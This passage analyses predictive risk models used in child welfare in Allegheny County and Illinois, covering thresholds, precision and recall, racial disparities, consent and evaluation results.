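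Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, write that the model is potentially seven times as cost-effective as an indicator of poverty when places are limited. That figure appears to be the ratio of two relative risks, 22 for the model and 3 for Medicaid. A relative risk compares flagged families with unflagged ones, and a better model also lowers the risk among the unflagged, so the ratio overstates the gain per place. The model finds about four times as many future removals per place as the Medicaid rule.

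### The ceiling on precision

A precision of 20% is better than it may seem, because the county offers more places than there are removals. Even a perfect model would give many places to children who would not be removed. In their 2020 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues calculate the highest possible precision as 1.8 / 5, or 36%. In the test data it was 244 / 662, or 36.9%.

The model reached 54% of that ceiling, and its recall is also 54%. These two percentages are always equal when places outnumber true cases, so once the county has fixed the share of places, precision adds no information about the model beyond recall. For the upper two tiers together, the ceiling is 6.3% and the model's precision is 6.1%, so precision there is low almost entirely because of the number of places.

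The county could raise the ceiling by offering fewer places or by counting a more common outcome. Across all 52,520 births, 39% of Priority families had at least one of four adversities: a child welfare case, an assessment for homelessness services, a jail booking of the mother, or her death. The base rate of this broader outcome is 4.6%, so the ceiling is 92%. A family counted as an error of inclusion because its child was not removed may still have needed help.

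### A reversed pair of figures

The abstract of the 2025 paper gives a "recall of 19.93%, and precision of 54.10%", as does the copy that Vaithianathan and colleagues placed in the repository of Auckland University of Technology. The two figures must be the wrong way round. If 54.1% of the 662 flagged children had been removed, that would be 358 removals, but there were only 244 in the whole test set. The error can be seen even without the counts, because precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share flagged, which is about 37%.

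The paper's results table describes its rows correctly but swaps two labels, calling the removal rate in the top 5% "recall" and the share of all removals found there "precision".

### When the error is an offer of help

Vaithianathan and colleagues consider a needless offer unlikely to harm the family that receives it, but it leaves a family with greater needs without a place. They are more concerned about missing a family that needs support, because the county then loses a chance to prevent harm. They do not assign a number to the harm from either error.

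The county did not need a cost ratio to set the threshold, that is, a figure for how many times worse a missed removal is than a needless offer. If a needless offer does no harm beyond using staff time, the ratio is unlimited and capacity alone sets the threshold. Even if needless offers do some harm, the county might want more places. Moving the whole Family Support tier into Priority would reach 104 more children who were later removed and add 3,100 needless offers, about 30 for each of those children. Anyone who thinks a missed removal is more than 30 times as bad as a needless offer would favour this if staff were available and the support prevented removals.

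Daro was less sure that the riskiest families should come first. Parents with lower scores may respond better to the existing programmes, and could lose places to families that do not take them up. First-time parents, who account for about 40% of births, can also seem less risky than they are because they have had no chance to acquire a child welfare record. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) replied in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) that Hello Baby would free up resources for those who need them most. This did not address Daro's point about which families would benefit.

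### Data, consent and mandated reporters

Critics dispute that a needless offer is harmless, and one of their complaints is about the data. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the model's developers, told TalkPoverty that the team wanted to build it on data available for everyone (*How an Algorithm Meant to Help Parents Could Target Poor Families*, 2019). Richard Wexler, director of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, answered that anyone could in theory appear in child protection, homelessness and criminal justice records, but "we know who's really going to be in it".

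The developers left out mental health and addiction treatment because the county has those records only for people with public insurance. But their final predictors include food aid for low-income mothers, time in public housing and whether private insurance paid for the birth, so Wexler is right that the data reflect poverty. Still, the model does much more than pick out poor families, since choosing among Medicaid families at random finds only a quarter as many removals per place.

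The county's approach to consent is also disputed. The county runs the model on every family that does not opt out, either at the hospital or within 20 days of a postcard sent to the home. Daro wrote that such passive consent is appropriate only if the risk is minimal and written consent is impractical. DHS replied that running the model "commits clients to nothing" and that the county has no institutional review board, the committee that would normally judge the question. NCCPR argues in *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022) that asking parents to opt in would be just as practical. It also quotes California's social services department, which called scoring a whole population in this way unethical.

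The county has promised that child welfare staff will never see the scores. Veale (2019), the other ethics reviewer, warned in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* of "function creep", in which an agency gradually uses a system for more than its original purpose. Veale recommended a binding public pledge. DHS referred the matter to a local task force on algorithms and keeps the scores permanently for research. The protection therefore depends on a policy that the county could change.

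Staff of the support programmes are also mandated reporters, whom the law requires to report suspected abuse or neglect. Daro worried that a worker who knows a family is high risk might be less forgiving of minor problems or report the family for dropping out. DHS wrote that workers would not know whether a referral came from the model, but according to the 2020 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues, the case system marks referrals that come from it.

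DHS accepted that closer contact could lead to more reports but called any such effect "trivial", citing a single 2017 paper. If some needless offers lead to needless investigations, the cost ratio is no longer unlimited, and the harm falls on the 530 Priority families in the test data whose children were not removed.

### One threshold and two base rates

Non-white children in the county are about twice as likely as white children to be removed from home by age three. The table compares the two groups at the Priority threshold. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated by combining shares from all births with precision from the test data.

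| | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 38,265 | 14,255 |
| Base rate of removal | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Share flagged for Priority | 3.0% | 10.4% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Recall | about 53% | about 55% |
| Share flagged among children not removed | about 2.3% | about 9.0% |

The last row is the false positive rate. For each true case flagged there are (1 − precision) / precision errors of inclusion. Counting the true cases as base rate × recall, as before, and dividing by the share of children who were not removed gives

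false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall, only the first term can differ. With a precision of 20% and a recall of 54% for both groups, the false positive rate would be 3.1% for white children and 6.7% for non-white children. The two rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no errors of inclusion. Vaithianathan and colleagues credit this result to Chouldechova (2017) and to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016).

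Changing the threshold for one group does not help. If the county raised it for non-white children until the tool was as precise for them as for white children, it would flag fewer of them and miss more of those who were later removed. An agency has to decide which measure matters most. The developers chose equal precision because Priority is a benefit, and they think families offered it should have similar needs whatever their race. They consider error rates more important when the decision is punitive, such as refusing parole. That reasoning is sound as long as an offer does not expose families to investigation. If it does, the difference between 2.3% and 9.0% matters too.

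The tool is not equally precise for removals, however. In the Priority tier, 248 of every 1,000 white children were removed, compared with 160 of every 1,000 non-white children, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Different base rates force a choice between measures, but they do not explain this gap. The score may overstate the risk for non-white families. Its predictors include past child welfare reports and court records, and the developers write that child protection and criminal justice agencies have long over-surveilled Black families. The same record could indicate less danger in a Black family than in a white one.

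The developers point out that the rates of any of the four adversities were much closer, at 404 per 1,000 for white children and 382 for non-white children. This is somewhat reassuring, although child welfare cases and jail bookings come from the same agencies. Child death rates, which do not come from those agencies, were also similar (20 and 18 per 1,000), but with wide margins of error.

### Smaller tiers, late offers and first results

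The tiers' shares have changed from 5% and 25%. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* (2024) includes slides by the programme's evaluators that show 4.1% of 2021 births in what appears to be the Priority tier and 19.4% in the tier below. Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) reports that by September 2023 the county was referring only the top 20% of families for individual follow-up. The programme started as a pilot in one part of the county and expanded to the whole county in October 2022.

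Some offers to families of babies born in 2021 came too late. The county ran the model about six weeks after birth. For 177 of the 495 babies in the top tier, the first event on record after birth was a child protection investigation, and for 16 it was removal from home. Across all tiers, half of the babies whose first event was removal had left home within two days. Removals this early count towards the model's recall, but an offer at six weeks cannot prevent them. In September 2023 the county introduced a version of the model that does not need birth records, so that staff can contact families sooner.

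Many families also decline. Between September 2020 and June 2023, the model flagged 6,218 of 30,682 births for the upper two tiers, and 2,355 families enrolled, only 325 of them with a Priority provider. Lery and Benatar report in *Hello Baby* (2026) that by 2023 staff had reached 79% of Priority families and 41% of those reached had enrolled, against a goal of 30%. About 32% of the tier therefore enrolled, so offering the programme to 5% of births fills places for about 1.6%. If the families who enrolled were as likely as the others in the tier to have a child removed, the Priority programme covered about 17% of future removals, compared with 54% for the whole tier.

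In a grant application, Allegheny County DHS (2020) planned a randomised trial, but the evaluators compared children born after the launch with those born earlier. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in a separate paper also called *Hello Baby*, found significantly fewer investigations and fewer substantiated investigations, but no significant effect on foster care placements, the outcome the model predicts.

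The fall in investigations is some evidence against the fear that Hello Baby would bring more families under suspicion, but the figure covers all births, so investigations of flagged families could still have risen. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the programme's effect from that of the COVID-19 pandemic, which began months before the launch. A better and inexpensive test would compare families just below the cutoff for band 20 with those just above it. The two groups have almost the same risk, but those below get less intensive support, so a difference in their outcomes would show whether the Priority tier helps.

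## The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County: a threshold set to catch the gravest cases

Hello Baby offers help to families whether or not anyone has reported them, but Allegheny County also scores families who have just been reported to its child protection hotline. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour calls, staff decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have been able to consult a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. An error of inclusion here can do more harm than a needless offer of help, because the investigating agency can take children away.

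State law divides these reports, which the county calls referrals, into two kinds. An allegation of abuse or severe neglect always leads to an investigation, whatever the score. The other kind, "general protective services", makes up roughly four in five referrals and covers neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. Staff can investigate these or close them, and between April 2010 and May 2016 they closed 52%. They could look up a family's past contact with child welfare, the jail or mental health services, but struggled to review all the records in the time they had, and nothing ensured that two screeners gave the same record the same weight.

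### From a probability to a score

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) describes the first version of the screening tool. The developers used 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child in each referral, and considered more than 800 possible predictors. They fitted one model to estimate the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if staff investigated, and another to estimate the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff closed the referral.

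The developers then ranked the probabilities from each model and cut the ranking into 20 equal groups. A child in the top 5% scores 20, a child in the next 5% scores 19, and so on down to 1. The score is a rank, so a 20 does not mean that foster care is likely. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, fewer than half of the children with the highest score are later removed from home. The boundaries between scores come from old records, so if the families reported in a later year are riskier, more than 5% of children will score 20.

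Staff see one result for the whole referral. In the first version, it was the highest score any child in the family received from either model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two siblings. The older scores 12 for foster care and 15 for a new report, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15.

### The first threshold

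The county wanted staff to investigate the highest-scoring referrals by default. Its leaders cared most about cases in which maltreatment kills or nearly kills a child. These cases are too rare to train a model on, so the developers instead used the 123 in the data that had a score to choose the threshold. They set it on the foster care score, aiming to capture as many of these children as possible.

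| Group | Share of referrals | Deaths and near-deaths | Placed in foster care within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 7 | 1.8% |
| Medium | 28% | 19 | 4.4% |
| High | 27% | 37 | 8.9% |
| Investigate by default | 24% | 60 | 22.3% |
| All | 100% | 123 | 9.7% |

The default covered 60 of the 123 deaths and near-deaths, or 49%, with 24% of referrals. For foster care, the outcome that the model predicts, precision is 22.3%. Recall follows from the identity between the two ways of counting true cases:

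recall = share flagged × precision / base rate = 0.24 × 0.223 / 0.097 = 55%.

Deaths and near-deaths occur in about 0.1% of records, so the same identity gives a precision of 0.001 × 0.49 / 0.24, or 0.2%. At the same threshold, the share of flagged records that have the outcome is about one in five or one in 500, depending on which outcome is counted.

The aim of capturing as many of the gravest cases as possible does not determine the threshold, because lowering the threshold never captures fewer. If the county had added the "high" group to the default, it would have covered 97 of the 123 cases (79%) with 51% of referrals. The developers give no reason for stopping at 24% of referrals. Capacity does not obviously explain the choice, since staff were already investigating 47% of all referrals. In effect, the county reserved about half of its investigations for the default and left the rest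 to the screeners' judgement.

The developers did not publish a cost ratio, although they wrote that society should want as few investigations as possible, other things being equal. The table allows a rough estimate of the ratio. The rate of foster placement right at the threshold must lie between the 8.9% of the "high" group and the 22.3% of the group above it. The county was therefore acting as if missing a future placement were between 3.5 and 10 times as bad as a needless investigation. If the outcome were death instead of placement, the ratio would be in the hundreds.

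The 49% figure also overstates the share of deaths the tool could help prevent, because it includes children whose injury preceded or prompted the referral. Only 18 scored referrals came more than 50 days before the incident, and half of those scored 15 or more, so at most nine could have reached a threshold score of 18. The developers treated the cases as markers of high-risk families and did not suggest that an investigation would have prevented them.

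The model did better than a simple rule. If staff flagged every family with at least two referrals in the past year, they would flag 21% of referrals, and 15% of those children would enter foster care within two years. Among the 21% of referrals with the highest scores, 27% of children did. But the developers' tests made the first version look somewhat better at ranking children than it was, because, as Vaithianathan and colleagues later found, siblings had been split between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it.

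### A default to investigate and a default to close

In November 2018, the county replaced the first version with one that predicts only removal from home. The developers dropped the model of repeat reports because a high score could simply reflect a custody dispute with many calls, and because reporting is the stage at which Black children are most over-represented. They also added the caller's allegation as a predictor, which the first version had not used.

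The new version came with two defaults, and supervisors can override either. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the share of referrals that each covered.

| Rule | Condition | Default | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score 18 or more, and a child aged 16 or under | Investigate | 24% |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score 10 or less, and every child aged 12 or over | Close | 4% |
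| Neither | All other referrals | None | 72% |

In October 2019 the county widened the second default to referrals with scores of 12 or less where every child is at least seven. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, found that the wider default covered 8.7% of referred children. Because of the age limits, staff do not close referrals by default when they involve young children, who are the most likely to die from maltreatment.

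The two cut-offs resemble Pauker and Kassirer's pair of thresholds, with the screener's judgment in place of the diagnostic test. The lower cut-off also implies a cost ratio. Of 1,741 records under the low-risk default in 2019–20, about 13 (0.75%) led to removal from home within 180 days. Closing all of them would be right unless a missed removal is more than about 130 times as bad as a needless investigation. Few people would object to closing them on these figures alone, but the figures include only the harm that the county found out about.

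### Why the top 15% of children make up 24% of referrals

Scores of 18, 19 and 20 each cover 5% of children, so a threshold of 18 should flag 15% of children. It flags 24% of referrals because a family takes the score of its highest-scoring child, which makes families with more children more likely to reach 18.

If siblings' scores were independent, a family with two children would have a 1 − 0.85² = 28% chance of reaching the threshold, and a family with three children would have a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance. If siblings always had the same score, the chance would be 15% for every family. Siblings share parents and records, so their scores are similar but not identical, and the real chance lies between these extremes.

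The ACLU illustrates the effect with an invented family whose children are 5, 10 and 15 years old and score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but staff see a high-risk referral because of the 15-year-old's score. One argument for this is that staff have to assess every child in the home, whichever one the caller names. But the developers mostly reported accuracy child by child, and the county applies the threshold family by family. An agency that planned its staffing from the child-level figure would expect 15 of every 100 referrals to be flagged, when the actual number would be 24.

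The share of children flagged also changes over time because the threshold is a fixed score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied the second version's scores to referrals from before the tool existed and found that 22.0% of children would have fallen under the high-risk protocol in 2015–16. The figure was 25.4% in 2019–20.

### Harm that nobody investigates

A recall of 55% means that the flagged group contained 55% of the children who entered foster care. The share of children in danger whom the tool finds may be different, because children usually enter care after an investigation. If staff close a referral and nobody calls again, the child counts as a correct negative, whatever happens at home.

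The developers said they would have liked data in which the county took no action after a report and researchers followed the children for two years, but nobody will ever have such data. They trained the second version on the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which staff had investigated, but staff now apply it to every referral it covers. Investigated families differ from the others in ways the records may not show, because a screener thought they needed a visit.

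Unreported harm can lower recall substantially. About 97 of every 1,000 referrals lead to foster care, and the first threshold flagged 54 of those, a recall of 56%. If 20 other children below the threshold suffered harm that nobody reported, true recall would be 54 / 117, or 46%. The data don't show whether the number of such children is 0, 20 or 100.

Errors of inclusion are also uncertain. A flag counts as a mistake if an investigation brings help and the child stays safely at home, and as a success if investigators remove a child who would have been safe. The ACLU objects that the tool predicts a decision made by the agency that uses it, so the tool can help produce the outcomes that later confirm its predictions. Investigators do not see the score, which limits this effect, but the score influences whether there is an investigation.

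Hospital records offer a partial check because they do not depend on the hotline's decisions. The developers linked the first version's scores to visits to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Among children whose highest score was 20, 3.14% had visited for an injury from physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who scored 1. The difference for accidental falls was small, 5.25% against 3.79%. One would expect this pattern if the score reflects danger as well as the agency's habits.

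The check on the second version was less reassuring. The odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. The developers ran the same test for cancer, which the score should not predict, and considered the link between the two weak. But for children who are not Black, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer and 1.60 for abusive injury, and the confidence interval for cancer excluded 1. For that group, the score may partly reflect how much children use this hospital.

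### When supervisors disagree with the score

The default was weak for its first two years. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff investigated 61% of the children whom the tool marked for mandatory investigation between December 2016 and November 2018. That was only 14 percentage points higher than the 47% rate for the "high" group. The rates for the "medium" and "low" groups were 42% and 31%. About a quarter of referred children were in the mandatory group, and they made up a little over a third of all the children investigated.

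The county's later review of the research cites a lower figure from Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), who found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of these defaults. The two figures cover different periods and may count different things.

Staff had reason to disagree with the score because they knew the allegation, which the first version of the tool left out. In the same study, screeners' decisions followed their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than the score. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed screeners and found that they used the details of the call to interpret what was happening in the family, then decided whether to trust the score. The screeners did not know which data went into it. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to learn what changed the score, and some felt pressure to follow it.

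During the first year, a technical fault gave some referrals the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later calculated the correct scores and found that screeners' decisions matched them better than the wrong scores they had been shown. If decisions had followed the score automatically, every wrong score would have been acted on.

Overrides became much rarer after the second version of the tool came into use. In 2019–20 staff investigated 82% of children under the high-risk default, and they overrode the low-risk default to investigate 19% of the children under it. Among high-risk children whose referral a supervisor closed, 2.8% were in foster care or otherwise out of the home within 180 days, compared with 9.3% of those whom staff investigated. Supervisors may have been good at spotting the safer families, but closing a referral also makes removal less likely because no investigator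 visits. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how many of the overrides were right.

### Two evaluations

The county hired researchers at Stanford University to evaluate the tool. The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, so the researchers had to compare periods before and after the launch.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children referred in 2015–16 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The share whom staff investigated fell from 48.2% to 46.2%. This share had already been falling before the tool was launched, and the tool and its accompanying policies seem to have stopped the decline. The county concluded that investigators' workload had not grown substantially. But referrals had increased, so by these figures the number of children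 investigated each month rose from about 790 to about 860.

Investigations became somewhat better targeted. The evaluators counted an investigation as accurate if the county then took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. That share rose from 42.9% to 46.6%, or about 24 more children a month, though the gain faded over time. The share of closed referrals with no new report within 60 days fell slightly, from 85.0% to 84.3%, a difference that could be chance. The county had also stopped requiring home visits for children aged four to six before closing a referral, and most of the drop was in that age group. The evaluators found no sign that screeners had become more consistent with one another, one of the county's aims.

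The second evaluation compares 2015–16 with the year starting in October 2019, when both defaults were in force. The table gives the share of children whose referral led to an investigation. For the earlier period, the evaluators grouped children using scores they calculated afterwards.

| Group | 2015–16, no tool | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31.3% | 19.5% |
| Low | 36.3% | 26.9% |
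| Medium | 46.5% | 40.0% |
| High | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| High-risk protocol | 50.8% | 81.9% |
| All | 45.4% | 49.7% |

Before the tool, the riskiest group by this score was no more likely to be investigated than the group below it, but the default made it more likely. Total workload also rose by 4.4 percentage points, or 1.8 after adjusting for changes in the families referred.

It is harder to tell whether children were better off. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by a third, from 8.0% to 5.3% after adjustment, but they fell by the same proportion after allegations of abuse, where the tool plays no part. The share of investigations that led to services fell by about a fifth in both groups. The county had changed several other rules in the meantime, including one that had automatically opened a case when an investigation lasted 60 days.

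The best evidence in the tool's favour is that the share of closed referrals leading to a new investigation and services within 180 days fell from 6.5% to 3.8%. Some of this drop must come from the county opening fewer cases of every kind, and the pandemic began in the middle of the period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince call the improvements modest and warn that nobody can separate the tool's effect from other changes.

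Their figures also allow a check on the tool's performance in use. Of 20,114 records in 2019–20, about 774 led to removal within 180 days, and about 417 of those were among the 5,113 under the high-risk protocol. Recall was 54%, almost the same as on the development data, although over a shorter period. Precision was 8.2%, about 2.1 times the base rate, compared with 2.3 times for the first version in the developers' table. The same calculation for 2015–16, when no score could influence anyone, gives a recall of 44% and a precision 2.0 times the base rate. Most of the apparent rise in recall came from flagging more children.

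### Racial disparities

In the second evaluation, Black children made up 47% of the records from 2015–16 and 53% of those from 2019–20. Whether the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children depends on which gap one measures.

Among children with similar scores and circumstances, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children shrank from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points, but this 1.6-point change could be chance (confidence interval −0.2 to 3.3). The gap narrowed clearly in the high-risk group, where staff investigated 59% of Black children and 52% of white children before the tool, and 78% of both afterwards. A screener who might have given a white family the benefit of the doubt now had to override the default of investigating.

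Among all children, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children grew from 6.7 to 13.5 points. Staff investigated 49.0% of Black children and 42.2% of white children in 2015–16, and 56.6% and 43.2% in 2019–20. Other rule changes may have contributed, but the default alone would tend to widen the gap, because it greatly raised the rate of investigation for the high-risk group and Black children are more likely to be in that group.

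Researchers who defend the tool compare children with equal scores, which makes sense if a score means the same thing for everyone. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), two of whom helped develop the tool, used referrals that it does not affect as a comparison group. They estimated that the tool cut the gap in investigations among the highest-risk referrals from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removals after an investigation from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Their design is stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison, but it also assumes that equal scores mean equal risk.

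The ACLU's audit challenges that standard. The auditors applied the weights of the model in use in 2021, and the current rules, to the county's records from 2010 to 2014. The tool would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. The audit counts a household as Black if the county recorded at least one person in the referral as Black. When the auditors scored each child separately, the two groups had similar shares of children at nearly every score. Giving each family the highest score among its children raised scores for both groups, but more for Black households, and larger families did not explain the difference.

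The county's data from 2017 imply almost the same disparity for the first version. Black children made up 37% of referrals and 51% of the group flagged for investigation by default, which means that 33% of Black children and 19% of other children were flagged. The developers had left race out of the model after finding that including it widened the disparity without capturing more deaths or near-deaths.

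The auditors also examined what individual predictors contributed. In 27% of referrals involving Black households, someone had a record with juvenile probation, compared with 9% of other referrals. When the auditors refitted the model without those records, the chance that it would rank a child who was later removed above one who was not fell from 0.739 to 0.737. The share of affected families labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. A record of mental health or addiction services for the alleged perpetrator could add up to three points, enough to move a family from 15 to the threshold of 18. The county holds such records only for people who use public services. Many predictors are based on whether a person was ever in a system, so a family cannot lower them.

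The audit shows that the choice of predictors and the family-level maximum are policy decisions with unequal effects. It does not show that the flagged families were safe, and the auditors say they are not trying to settle whether the tool is fair. As with Hello Baby, a single threshold will flag more people in a group with a higher base rate, and here nobody knows the true base rate of harm in either group. The hospital data give some reason for concern, because a high-risk label was less closely linked to later abusive injury among Black children (odds ratio 1.23) than among other children (1.60).

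In a 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the tool has improved decisions and reduced racial disparities, and that many of the public's fears do not appear justified. It points out that staff can always override the score and that investigators never see it. The evaluators had been more guarded. In 2019, when the county reported smaller disparities in opened cases, they found "no large or consistent differences" across racial groups in the tool's effects.

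Cheng and colleagues (2022), whose work the ACLU cites, found that racial disparities in investigations were smaller than they would have been if screeners had always followed the tool's advice. If that is right, the narrower gaps are partly due to screeners' overrides, which the county has worked to reduce.

### Randomised tests in Colorado

Researchers in Colorado avoided the problems of a before-and-after comparison by using chance to vary whether child welfare staff had a score.

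Grimon and Mills (2022) ran a randomised trial of a similar model for screening calls in Larimer County. According to the Allegheny review, access to the tool halved the gap between Black and white children in investigations and reduced the gap in hospital stays for child injuries by 56%. The second result matters more than any from Allegheny County, because a hospital stay for an injury is a more direct measure of harm than a foster placement. Both figures are proportions of the original gaps, so the absolute gains depend on how large those gaps were.

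Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2023) also ran a randomised trial in Colorado and looked at how staff used the information. Access to the score cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%. Staff relied on the score less when they had better information from other sources, much as the Pittsburgh screeners had relied less on scores that were wrong.

The first trial is evidence that a score can make decisions more equal, and the second is evidence that it saves a little time without replacing judgement. Both trials varied access to a score, not the threshold, so an agency cannot use them to decide whether its threshold should be 18 or 16. It could find out by randomly choosing whether to apply the default to referrals that score just below its threshold.

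### The tool in 2024

In April 2024 the county was still using the tool, by then in its third version, in a call centre that made more than 80 screening decisions a day. The thresholds had not changed since 2019. A score of 18 or more led by default to an investigation if there was a child under 16 in the home, and a score of 12 or less led by default to closure if every child was at least seven.

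The county planned to train new screeners in how the model works and to tell them when their overrides had improved or worsened decisions. It also wanted to measure the tool's effect on children's safety, which neither Stanford evaluation had measured directly. Another idea was to replace the single score with several, each for a different outcome. The county would then have to choose a threshold for each, and could no longer rely on a foster care score to find the children most likely to die.

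## Child safety alerts in Illinois: more warnings than staff could use

Allegheny County's developers thought that deaths and near-deaths were too rare to train a model on, so they predicted foster care instead. The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) bought a tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, that was meant to predict the rare outcome directly. It gave children with a past or current investigation a score from 1 to 100, which the department described as their risk of being killed or severely injured in the next two years. DCFS began using the tool in May 2016 and announced in December 2017 that it was dropping the program.

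The tool came from Eckerd, a non-profit that runs child welfare services, and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology. Lindert (2016) testified to Congress that it began in Hillsborough County, Florida, where Eckerd took over services in 2012 after nine children had died of maltreatment in less than three years. The developers looked for features shared by past cases with bad outcomes. GCN (2016) reports that they found 15, including a child under three, young parents and a parent's lover in the home. The software then checked current cases for the same features. Eckerd Kids, as the non-profit was then called, described the purpose as "intensive monitoring and caseworker coaching".

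### Thousands of children at 90 or above

Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the Chicago Tribune's findings from the department's internal data. More than 4,100 children had a "probability" of death or injury of 90% or more, and 369 of them, all under nine, had a probability of 100%. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. Meanwhile, children without a high score kept dying, including 17-month-old Semaj Crosby, who was found dead in April 2017 after at least ten investigations.

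The department's director, Beverly Walker, told the newspaper that the $366,000 programme "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017). The department's contracts with Eckerd and Mindshare were already due to end in January 2018, according to Illinois DCFS's *Second Triannual Interim Status Report on the B.H. Implementation Plan* (2017), a court filing from June. In the filing, the department said it might replace Mindshare's software with its own.

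### Why a score of 90 could not mean 90%

If the scores had been calibrated probabilities, at least 90% of the 4,100 children, or about 3,700, would have died or been seriously injured within two years. *Rauner officials release child abuse data* (Hodge, 2018) reports that Illinois investigators attributed about 75 deaths a year to abuse or neglect, or 150 in two years. The whole country had about 3,470 such deaths in 2016 and 2017, based on the 1,750 that Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* gives for 2016 and the 1,720 that the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* estimates for 2017. Illinois's rate of such deaths in 2016 was slightly below the national rate.

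These counts leave out serious injuries, which the score also covered. If 150 of the 3,700 children had died, about 3,550 would have had serious injuries, or 24 for every death. Hodge reports that investigators were confirming abuse or neglect of about 51 children a day, or 37,000 in two years. Nationally, 18% of confirmed victims were physically abused, which would be about 6,800 of the 37,000. The 3,700 children who died or were seriously injured, all from the small group scoring 90 or above, would then equal more than half the number physically abused in the entire state. Neglect can also injure a child badly, so the comparison is not proof, but a total that high is very hard to believe.

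The scores look just as implausible for families receiving "intact family services", which support parents whose children stay at home after a finding of abuse or neglect. According to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018), 20% to 30% of these cases carried a 90% "probability" of death or serious injury. If those scores were accurate, at least 18% to 27% of the families would have had a child die or suffer serious harm within two years. Between 2010 and 2017, about 31,000 families received these services and 91 children died of any cause, including illness, while their family's case was open, or 0.3 deaths per 100 families. Cases usually stay open for a year or less rather than two, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

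A score of 100 is wrong as a probability regardless of the injury count, because it would mean that each of the 369 children was certain to be harmed.

### Similarity to past cases

The non-profit, later called Eckerd Connects, replied that a score measured how closely a child matched the historical cases and did not mean that death or serious injury would result. It called the wording on the department's portal confusing and said it had corrected the wording as soon as someone pointed out the problem.

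Invented numbers show the difference between the two meanings. Suppose 100 children in the historical data died, and 90 of them were under three and lived with young parents and a parent's new partner. Someone could then call a new case with all these features a 90% match. But suppose 3,000 of 100,000 current families also have these features, and 100 children in the current families will die, 90 of them in the matching group. The chance of death in a matching family is 90 / 3,000, or 3%. The 90% is recall, the share of deaths that fit the pattern, and the 3% is precision.

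Eckerd's explanation is plausible because it accounts for the very high scores, but it is harder to reconcile with the alerts that staff saw. The Office of the Inspector General describes cases that came with a 99% probability of death or serious injury "within 24-months". A measure of similarity has no time limit, so anyone reading such an alert would take it for a forecast.

A similarity score can still rank cases for a fixed number of reviewers, as the Hello Baby score does for a fixed share of places, if children with higher scores are at greater risk.

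### Under 3% of 150,000 cases

Eckerd also objected that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years, and that the 369 were less than a quarter of 1%. Both claims are correct: 4,100 is 2.7% of 150,000, and 369 is 0.246%. The total is plausible, since Buchman reports from a state audit that investigations rose from 67,732 to 75,037 between 2015 and 2017. The Chronicle of Social Change puts the 4,100 at about 2% of the children assessed, perhaps because many cases involve more than one child.

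An agency cannot judge from a percentage of cases whether it has enough staff. The 4,100 alerts over two years averaged about 39 a week, but they were concentrated in some parts of the system. If 20% to 30% of intact family cases scored 90 or more, a caseworker with 18 families had about four or five such cases.

The department's limit was 10 families per worker, but the Office of the Inspector General found that many of the private agencies averaged as many as 18. The agencies' contracts did not allow them to decline cases. After the first month, the contracts provided for one visit a month to each family, and the department added no money, staff or visits for families with extreme scores. The worker assigned to Semaj Crosby's family had at least 18 open cases.

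Investigators were overloaded too. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *B.H. v. Johnson*, lawyers for children in the department's care asked a federal court on 7 December 2017, the day after the news about the tool, to enforce limits on investigators' caseloads. The judge denied the motion in September 2018.

With caseloads like these, front-line staff had no spare time for any alerts. The capacity threshold for work beyond their existing cases was above 100, so they could follow a recommendation to do more for one family only by taking time from another.

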